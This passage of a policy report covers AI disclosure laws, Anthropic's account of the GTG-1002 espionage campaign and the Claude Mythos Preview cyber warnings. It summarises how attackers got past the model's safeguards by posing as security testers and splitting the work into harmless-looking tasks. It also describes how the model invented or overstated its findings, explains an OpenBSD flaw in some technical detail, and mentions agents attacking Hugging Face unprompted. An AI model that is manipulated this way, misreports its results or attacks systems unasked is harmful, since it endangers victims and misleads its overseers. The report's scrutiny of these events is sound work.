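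California has taken a different approach to auditing, with two laws that do not require developers to hire an auditor. SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary system for independent verification organisations to assess AI models. These organisations must show appropriate expertise, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The register may help meet the demand for auditors that Illinois will create in 2028.

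Newsom has also signed an executive order calling for research into a kill switch for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 1047 would have required developers to have a kill switch.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

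The act leaves the details of how to do these things to the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a simpler way to show that they comply, but the duties apply whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused.

The safety chapter's list of systemic risks starts with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Developers must consider whether a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or increases the harm they could do. The list also includes cyber offence, such as automated vulnerability discovery and exploit writing. The code therefore covers criminals who use a model as a tool, a case that California's cyber clause largely leaves out.

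According to BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer that signs the code must give the European Commission's AI Office a Model Report before placing a model on the market. The report describes the model and its behavior, the risks the developer identified, the tests it ran, the safeguards it added and its reasons for concluding that release is acceptable. The AI Office can therefore see reasoning that a public system card might omit. The developer must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

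The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026 for models released after they took effect in August 2025. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025). The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if its scientific advisers raise an alarm, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

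The AI Office may soon have more models to examine than the code's drafters expected. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the drafters said they wrote the safety chapter for only about five to 15 developers, and warned that the 10^25 presumption could become a poor guide to which models are most advanced.

### A model that crosses its biology threshold

Suppose a San Francisco developer with $2 billion in revenue has signed the EU code and is preparing a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. On 1 March 2027, its testers conclude that the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, which crosses the company's threshold. The company plans to release the model in the United States and Europe on 1 June.

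On 1 March the developer does not have to report to any of the three states, because crossing a threshold is not a critical safety incident. But California requires the developer to follow its own published framework. If the developer promised tighter security in that framework for a model that crosses the threshold and fails to provide it, the attorney general can sue.

California might receive its first official notice in April, if the developer's staff are already using the model and the developer's quarterly summary is due. The summary would cover the model's biological abilities only if the developer had assessed them as a risk of internal use. The emergency office would have to restrict access to staff who need the information. SB 53 expressly allows the office to forward incident reports to federal officials but has no similar provision for these summaries, so it is unclear whether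 the office could alert a federal biosecurity agency.

By 1 June, the developer must publish a transparency report with its risk assessment and the result. California and New York require the same contents, and Illinois largely copied California's law. New York's financial regulator would also have received the company's identity and ownership details, which contain no information about biology. None of the three laws gives officials a specific power to stop the release if they find the safeguards too weak. They can investigate and seek penalties if they suspect the company has lied or broken its framework. In Illinois, an outside auditor could check the company's compliance from 2028.

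The European Commission would know about the model earlier. The AI Act requires a developer to notify it within two weeks of a model's training passing 10^25 operations, or of the developer learning that it will. This notice need not mention biology. The developer would explain the crossing and the safeguards in the Model Report due by 1 June. The AI Office could then ask for the underlying test results, examine the model and, if necessary, have the developer restrict or withdraw it. A developer that released the model only in the United States would not have to submit a Model Report.

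Suppose that in July the developer catches a customer using the model to plan a biological attack and closes the account before anyone is harmed. SB 53 would not require a report, because no harm has occurred and no model has deceived its developer. The five possible cases of biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 do not appear to fit any of the law's four categories either.

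### Can officials act on what they are told?

Supporters of disclosure argue that officials know too little about AI to write good rules yet, but should not wait until they know everything. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and 12 other contributors, says California's SB 53 addresses this by collecting evidence for future laws. It says the law inspired those in New York and Illinois, but that California still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. One contributor has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, though acting on the report's criticisms would bring both companies more scrutiny.

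Disclosure also lets courts enforce a company's promises. In 2025, Anthropic risked only its reputation if it broke its safety policy, but it and its largest competitors now also risk a lawsuit. SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks when they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. In the example above, an employee could do this on 1 March, three months before the public report. This may be the quickest way for a biological warning to reach California officials under SB 53, but it depends on an employee being willing to risk their career.

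The case against these laws is that they mostly require reports after something has gone wrong. Late reports are tolerable for some cyber incidents, because officials can still warn other potential victims and patch systems. But a biological attack that has killed 50 people may already be an epidemic, and health officials would probably learn little from a report 15 days later that hospitals had not already told them. A report's usefulness also depends on who receives it. The EU's AI Office can examine a model and have it restricted, while California's emergency office can mainly review a report and pass it on.

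Industry groups object to the cost and to what Levi and colleagues call an emerging patchwork of state laws. The patchwork objection is stronger for deadlines and forms than for substance, since the three states share most of their definitions. Federal bills that would override state laws could remove these differences, along with the duties the state laws impose.

California could close part of the gap by requiring private notice as soon as a model crosses a dangerous threshold. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have partly done this. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed amendments that would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded one of their own thresholds and to record how they responded. The final law requires only a summary of test results when the model is released.

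Early notice would give officials time to ask for the tests, consult biosecurity specialists and prepare health agencies before release. It would also give companies a reason to set their thresholds higher, since they choose the level that triggers the notice. Legislators could prevent this by writing the thresholds into law, but they would need experts to determine how much help from a model is too much and to update the thresholds as models improve.

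## Anthropic's report of an AI-run espionage campaign, November 2025

On 13 November 2025, seven weeks before California's disclosure law took effect, Anthropic published an account of cyberattacks that people had carried out with its model. Unlike earlier warnings, which were forecasts, this account described past events that few outsiders could check, so officials had to decide whether to believe the company.

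### What Anthropic said had happened

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had detected the campaign in mid-September. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group it called GTG-1002. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions" but did not name the victims.

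The attackers used Claude Code, a product that lets Anthropic's Claude model write and run software with little supervision. They chose the targets and built a system that handed out tasks to several copies of the model. To get past its safeguards, they claimed to work for security firms testing their clients' defences and split the operation into small jobs that each looked harmless. The model then explored networks, looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, mostly with open-source tools that security professionals also use.

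Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In a summary of the report, it said people had to step in at perhaps four to six decision points in each hacking campaign, such as approving the move from exploring a network to breaking in. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings.

Anthropic said it based the 80 to 90% figure on the pace of the activity, the number of requests and the patterns in them, but it did not publish a calculation. The figure is also easy to misread, because the few tasks people do may be essential to the attack. If an attack consists of 100 tasks and people do 15, those 15 may include choosing the victim and deciding what to steal.

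The company corrected another number within a day. Its summary had said the model made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The corrected version said thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". Anthropic argued that this pace proved the model was working autonomously. The pace rules out a person typing each request, but a simple script can also send several a second, so the pace alone doesn't show how much the model was deciding for itself.

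Anthropic also reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks.

Over the ten days after detecting the campaign, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and contacted authorities it did not name. Some officials therefore knew about the campaign well before the public did.

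### The reaction in Washington and Beijing

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, responded to the report by calling for tougher AI regulation, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry told The New York Times that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

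On 26 November, 13 days after Anthropic published its report, House Homeland Security Committee chairman Andrew Garbarino and two subcommittee chairmen, all Republicans, asked Amodei to testify. They wrote in their letter that the incident "demonstrates" what a well-resourced state-sponsored group can now do with commercial American AI (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). Their summary included the model's errors, but all 12 of their footnotes lead back to Anthropic's report or to one Wall Street Journal article about it. The committee was a little more cautious in the headline of its announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), which described the operation as "partially autonomous".

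Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, to appear before two subcommittees on 17 December alongside witnesses from Google, the encryption company Quantum Xchange and a cybersecurity investment firm. The official transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), shows members of both parties treating Anthropic's account as fact. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican, said that "the proof of concept is there". Members' questions did not cover how Anthropic knew who was behind the attacks, or the doubts that security researchers had been raising for a month.

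Some members made stronger claims than Anthropic had. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said the Chinese government had launched the "first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country that we know of". Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chaired the hearing, called it an intentional attack to undermine the United States. Graham had described the targets in his written statement as "foreign governments and global companies". Some of those companies may well be American, but Anthropic had not said that the campaign was aimed at the United States. Brecheen spoke of attacks with little to no human involvement, but Graham had stressed in his statement that the model still needed a person's approval at several points.

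Magaziner pressed Graham on why Anthropic had taken about two weeks to notice the attackers. Graham replied that they had hidden where their traffic came from, divided the work into harmless-looking pieces and deceived the model about the purpose of the work. Magaziner suggested that a model should immediately flag anyone who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in their own systems. That would catch some attackers but also flag security staff, who make the same request every day.

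Democrats spent much of their time attacking President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China. Graham agreed that the United States should keep its lead in computing power and warned that Chinese developers with enough chips could train models with equal or better hacking abilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in export controls as well as a security one, because they hold back its Chinese competitors.

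### What the sceptics wanted to see

Security researchers were much less willing than members of Congress to take Anthropic's word. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that the company had published no indicators of compromise, CyberScoop reported. These are traces an attack leaves behind, such as the addresses of the computers it came from or the tools it used. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, an article on the University of Melbourne's website, explains that an organisation finding the same traces in its own records can infer that the same group attacked it. The article contrasts Anthropic's report with the detailed indicators in an advisory on Chinese state-sponsored espionage by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its foreign partners.

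Anthropic's report included no indicators of compromise, so a bank that read it could not search its network for GTG-1002, and outside researchers could not compare the campaign with the known habits of Chinese groups. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a security consultant who noted that the report gave no hint of how Anthropic had identified the attackers and rated it "90% Flex 10% Value".

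Some researchers also questioned how important the attacks were. Beaumont said the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing detection tools could catch them. He concluded that "the operational impact should likely be zero", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). Other researchers said that AI agents could not yet complete multi-step tasks unaided and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools.

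Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports. His doubt was reasonable, since models often refuse security professionals' legitimate requests. Another researcher, Daniel Card, dismissed Anthropic's report as a marketing stunt, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

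Anthropic ended its report by advising security teams to try AI for defence, and it sells a product that can do this work. But Anthropic also told customers in the report that spies had used that product to break into a handful of organisations, a claim that a company would be unlikely to invent as advertising.

### LeCun's reply to Murphy

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, objected to the report's politics as well as its evidence. "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," he told Murphy in a post quoted by IBTimes UK in *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He accused those people of using dubious studies to frighten the public so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. On 14 October, a month before the report came out, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, had made a similar charge of regulatory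 capture against Anthropic, according to Pietsch (2025), *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta had built much of its AI strategy on releasing models that anyone could download. His charge also fits poorly with Anthropic's requests to Congress in December, none of which would ban open models. Graham asked for a firmer legal basis for government testing by CAISI, better channels for sharing information about threats, more AI tools for defenders, light transparency rules for the largest developers, and controls on chip exports.

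LeCun was right that the report could help the case for restricting open models, though that doesn't make the report false. Anthropic could watch the attackers and close their accounts only because they were using a model it ran itself. A developer cannot do this once people have downloaded its model.

### How far Anthropic answered

In his testimony, Graham explained the attribution for the first time. He said Anthropic had high confidence in it because of technical evidence from the network the attackers used to hide their location. The targets also matched known Chinese targets, and the operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and observed Chinese national holidays.

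The working hours and holidays are weak evidence by themselves. They suggest that the operators were in China, but they would fit a criminal gang there as well as a state agency, and another country's spies could imitate them. The technical evidence is probably stronger, but Anthropic did not publish it.

Graham also said that Anthropic had collected technical indicators and shared them with partners, including other AI developers with which it has agreements to share threat information. Those partners could then check their own systems for the same group. Beaumont's complaint still applied to any hospital, university or other organization that had only the public report and so could not run the same checks.

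Graham agreed with sceptics that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new attack techniques, writing that it had instead applied existing methods at scale. His preliminary estimate was that one person using Claude could do the work of a ten-person team. The remaining disagreement is about whether it matters that familiar attacks are becoming less labour-intensive.

Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter who testified beside Graham, gave good reasons to think that it does. A Verizon report he cited found that organisations had fully fixed only about 54% of the known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, and took a median of 32 days, while attackers can start exploiting known flaws on a large scale in a median of five days. A detection tool that would stop a familiar attack doesn't help an organisation that hasn't installed it, and attackers who can work on 30 targets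 at once will find more such organisations.

Coates also mentioned new Stanford research in which an AI agent outperformed nine out of ten professional testers at finding vulnerabilities in a live network. The test was authorised and involved no theft, but it weakens the claim that agents in late 2025 could not handle work with many steps. That claim became much harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Both cases make Anthropic's description of what GTG-1002 did more believable without confirming it.

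Anthropic repeated the main claim in its October 2026 share prospectus, where a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. The prospectus is still Anthropic's own account, so it should not count as a second source.

### From belief to policy

The hearing produced offers to cooperate but no new obligations. Ogles called the report a wake-up call and proposed a working group with industry that would report back to Congress. He warned that promises to share information would be "all platitudes" without regular conversations. Axios described the working group as one the subcommittee could form. The subcommittee held another hearing on AI security on 4 June 2026, which included witnesses from Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Graham also helped lead a closed congressional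 briefing on Claude Mythos Preview, according to CyberScoop.

The hearing did not make clear who in government would handle the next such report. Brecheen asked Graham which part of the Department of Homeland Security had worked with Anthropic, so that he could thank its staff, and Graham offered to follow up later. When asked what the department and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, can see when someone misuses an AI tool, Graham said he was not familiar with the details. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, noted in a written statement that CISA had lost hundreds of employees that year.

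Graham's request for a stronger CAISI had made little progress a year later. The centre still had a small budget and depended on voluntary agreements. The committee's work on GTG-1002 belongs at the first level on the scale of government responses, noting the warning. Anthropic took the steps that directly protected the targets, such as closing accounts and alerting victims.

Members of Congress seemed to believe this report more readily than Amodei's 2023 forecast about biological weapons. The forecast had alarmed senators, but it concerned something that might happen within two or three years. In 2025 House members were discussing an event that had already happened, with a date, a number of targets and a culprit. The culprit may have mattered as much as the evidence, because both parties already regarded China as the country's main cyber adversary and needed little persuading that it had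 found a new way to spy, whereas Amodei's warning to the Senate had not involved such a familiar opponent.

Security specialists reacted in the opposite way. Anthropic was reporting real attacks rather than predicting them, so researchers expected the technical evidence that usually comes with such a report. Anthropic could have done more to meet that expectation by publishing some of its indicators, or by asking a government agency to examine the evidence and state publicly whether it agreed.

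## Claude Mythos Preview and the financial and cyber authorities

Anthropic's next major cyber warning was about possible future attacks. On 7 April 2026, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. American financial officials briefed the country's largest banks the same day.

### From private briefings to Project Glasswing

Anthropic began warning people privately before the announcement. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) says that Anthropic's researchers had tested the model on real software for about a month. Several companies had already used it for weeks, so the warnings to industry must have begun in March. A source quoted by Claims Journal said Anthropic had also briefed senior US officials before the release, but gave no dates. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that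 the company briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the restricted release of Mythos Preview. Eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did not plan to make the model generally available, and said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models of this class widely.

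The plan was to give defenders a head start. According to *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026), Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months, and Chinese developers to offer downloadable ones a year to 18 months later. A flaw that a Glasswing partner fixed in April would be useless to a criminal who got a comparable model in August, if everyone had installed the fix.

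### What outsiders could check

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Outsiders could examine only a few of them in April, because more than 99% were still unfixed and publishing their details would have helped attackers.

The best-documented example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. It didn't check where a reported range started. An attacker could send a starting number so far out of bounds that the arithmetic overflowed, and OpenBSD would treat it as lying both before and after the same gap. The system would then delete the only entry in its list, try to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crash. Anyone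 who could connect to the machine could crash it repeatedly. The search that found the flaw took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000.

Anthropic also described a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, and a chain of flaws in Linux that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine. Automated tools had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without detecting the flaw, but Anthropic conceded that an attacker would struggle to turn it into a working exploit. The three cases show that the model could find flaws that people and tools had missed, though old flaws aren't always dangerous.

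For some of the unpatched flaws, Anthropic published a hash, a short string of characters computed from its report on the flaw. Changing one letter of the report would produce a different string. Once the flaw is fixed, Anthropic can publish the report, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that the company had the same report in April. Until then, the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or serious.

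The figure of "thousands" is based partly on a sample. Security contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from this to the unreviewed findings. But Anthropic sends its reviewers the findings that look most severe, so the sample may not represent the rest.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic was more worried about the model's ability to exploit software flaws than its ability to find them. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. The company also said that some of its engineers with no formal security training had asked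 the model to find a way into a system overnight and woken up to a complete exploit. That story is the closest thing in the announcement to evidence of uplift, but Anthropic gave no numbers, and engineers at an AI company know far more about software than most people.

In June, the research group Epoch AI combined public results from about 15 tests, mostly of exploit development, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. Some results came from developers themselves, but the pattern held across tests from several organisations.

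Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. In April, 21 notable organisations reported 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, and in May 262% more, but they were also spending far more on looking for them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it had done better than the AI tools the project already used, though those tools may have left little to find. The model's main advantage in discovery may be that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better, which saves a lot of time for the people who check each report.

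### The meeting at the Treasury

Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell called the meeting at short notice. The heads of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended, according to Bloomberg Government. Regulators classify all the invited banks as important to the stability of the financial system. Some people familiar with the meeting said Powell's presence showed that the worry was about that system and was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic.

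JPMorgan was the only bank among the named Glasswing partners, but its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, could not attend. The other bank chiefs heard about a model their own security teams may not have been able to use. Anthropic didn't name the 40 or so additional organisations with access, so some of the other banks may have been among them.

Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, gave the fullest official account. He said Bessent and Powell had discussed the cyber risks with the bankers, and he told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". In its announcement, Anthropic presented the restriction as its own decision and tied wider release to better safeguards, without mentioning official approval. Both accounts could be true. If Hassett's is, the government had an informal say over when a company could release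 a model two months before the June executive order set up a voluntary review.

None of the public accounts mentions a deadline, a new rule or a request for banks to report back. Anthropic's advance briefings may help explain how officials were able to act on the day of the announcement.

Other central banks followed within days. The Bank of Canada and Canada's finance ministry met with Canadian bank executives on 10 April to discuss cybersecurity, and a ministry spokesperson confirmed that Anthropic's model was one of the topics. Bloomberg, citing the Telegraph, reported that the Bank of England would ask bank and insurance executives how they were preparing. These meetings spread the warning to more institutions and let regulators ask how ready those institutions were, but did not require them to fix anything.

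### The White House and a company it had tried to ban

The administration took the warning seriously despite its hostility to Anthropic. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's products after a contract dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge blocked enforcement of Trump's directive in March, but an appeals court declined in April to suspend the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

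On 17 April a White House official said that chief of staff Susie Wiles planned to sound out Amodei about Mythos, and that the government would need to evaluate any new technology before using it. The administration wanted to use Mythos even though it was fighting Anthropic in court. By 21 April, national cyber director Sean Cairncross and the Treasury were both negotiating for access, according to Axios.

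David Sacks, who in 2025 had accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators, said on a podcast that this warning was "more on the real side". He reasoned that models that write better code will also find more bugs and get better at combining them into exploits. A critic's agreement is more persuasive than a partner's, but Sacks argued from the general trend and cited no test of Mythos.

### The British tests

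Officials could check the warning because UK AISI had run its own tests of the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published within ten days of the announcement, describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to do this.

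Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of expert-level exercises in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. But Mythos Preview failed to finish a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment.

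In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of 10 attempts, up from three for the earlier version. This is weak evidence of improvement because, with so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time by chance. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower" three times, which is stronger evidence of progress.

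According to Epoch AI, Glasswing partners had been using the stronger version since 7 April. AISI's first report therefore covered a weaker model than the one already in use. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also completed "The Last Ones" in three of 10 attempts, matching the result that had looked exceptional in April.

AISI's simulations, called cyber ranges, had no active defenders, lacked some common security tools and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network, so it did not have to trick an employee or break in from outside. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

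The test supports a warning to poorly protected organisations more than it supports the claim that Mythos could bring down the largest banks. On the range, a model could set off an alarm at step 6 and still complete all 32 steps. Staff at a large bank might have disconnected the infected machine before step 7, but at a small clinic with no security team the alarm might go unnoticed, so the range gives a fair picture of how that attack could go.

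On the other hand, AISI capped how much text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker with more money could get further than the model did in the tests.

AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Its earlier estimate was every eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends, but AISI could not say by how much because Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt.

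### Senator Warner's account of an NSA test

At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that Mythos had broken into nearly all of the government's classified systems "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. People shared the remark online as confirmation that an AI had hacked the NSA.

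The exercise Warner described was authorised. An unnamed US official, quoted in KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, said that intelligence agencies and Anthropic had tested sensitive systems together through Project Glasswing. The official said the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but had not necessarily been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

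The Economist's Shashank Joshi, whose article helped spread the quotation, later warned against taking it literally. He thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*. He said he should have added those caveats.

Warner was repeating what Rudd had told him while arguing for compulsory testing of new models. Officials have not published how many systems the exercise covered, what access the testers started with or how serious the flaws were. The anonymous official's version is more modest and fits AISI's results better, but it also comes from a single person who can't be questioned. Until the NSA says more, the claim is a poor basis for a new law or for a bank's defences.

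### CISA's three-day deadline

In April, CISA, the agency responsible for passing cyber warnings to power plants, hospitals and banks, had no access to Mythos Preview, according to two sources who spoke to Axios. Anthropic had briefed CISA, but the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting as much as $707 million from its next budget. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like". Axios could not establish whether these problems explained the lack of access.

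CISA issued the most concrete American order on 10 June, 64 days after the Mythos announcement. Its directive requires civilian federal agencies to fix a vulnerability within three days if it meets all four of these conditions:

- the affected system is exposed to the public internet;
- attackers are known to be using the flaw already;
- they can automate the attack;
- a successful attack gives them total control of the system.

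The agency must also check whether anyone broke in before it installed the fix. Less urgent flaws get more time. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell under the three-day deadline and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new timetable.

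CISA (2026) explained that AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks on those who haven't installed it. A patch shows attackers the flaw it fixes, and Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview could turn such known flaws into exploits. CyberScoop adds that the directive reflects priorities in the executive order Trump had signed the week before. Mythos was therefore part of the background to the directive, but CISA did not name it as the cause.

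The directive does much less about zero-day vulnerabilities. If Mythos finds a flaw in a government web server before any attacker does, the flaw won't be on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, so the three-day deadline won't apply, even if a patch is ready. If attackers find it first and no patch exists, the agency has nothing to install. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that CISA's guidance does not address flaws without a patch and calls the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic".

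Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, also doubted that more than a hundred agencies could patch in three days, and expected such deadlines to come up often. In 2025, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the list, down from 38% a year earlier, and took a median of 43 days. CISA responds that agencies can save time by postponing minor fixes.

Private companies do not have to follow the directive. But FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for government use, will make matching rules compulsory by the same December date. Those rules will apply to some large technology suppliers, but not to banks or hospitals.

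### The Five Eyes statement

On 22 June the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint call to action. They expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). CyberScoop reports that they expected advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, even if AI companies tried to restrict them.

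The signatories included Andersen and the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate. Officials in these positions see classified intelligence, but the signatories cited no specific classified source, so readers have to rely on their standing. A security manager could use the statement to get a larger budget from a reluctant board. The statement imposed no duty on companies, and its forecast largely agreed with what Clark had said in April.

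### Bank supervision and the letter of 3 June

Bank examiners can go further than a briefing by inspecting a bank's defences and ordering it to correct weaknesses. Regulators have also made banks hold some capital against losses from cyberattacks and other operational failures.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, accused the administration of weakening those powers. In a letter to Bessent published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) on 3 June, she complained that he and the banking agencies had "merely convened a meeting" with bank chiefs and asked Anthropic for access, without changing course on deregulation. She wrote the letter on her own behalf, not the committee's.

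She objected most specifically to a rule that two bank regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had proposed in October 2025. It would narrow the definition of an "unsafe or unsound" practice, which examiners rely on when they take action against a bank. Harm to the bank's finances would have to be likely, not just possible. She said the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision had made similar changes, and cited a 2025 report that the Fed planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%.

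A bank might take two months to patch its public website but never have suffered a breach. An examiner could easily show that an attack was possible, but would find it much harder to show that one was likely to damage the bank's finances, particularly if the flaw was newly discovered and nobody had used it yet. AI tools that find flaws faster than banks can fix them would make such cases more common.

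Warren has long criticized bank deregulation. The proposal accepts that cybersecurity failings could count as unsafe, and the agencies argue that examiners should concentrate on material financial risks instead of paperwork. The proposal and the reported staff cuts came before Mythos, so they were not a response to Anthropic's warning. The timing still supports her narrower point that officials told banks to take precautions while reducing their own ability to check whether banks had done so.

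### Britain's tests and its missing law

British officials had better public evidence than their American counterparts. AISI published detailed results twice in about a month, and Epoch AI's index includes those results but none from CAISI. AISI shares its findings with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organisations on basic protections such as installing updates, controlling access and keeping logs. That advice fits the range results, because it would help most in the weakly defended networks that Mythos could attack.

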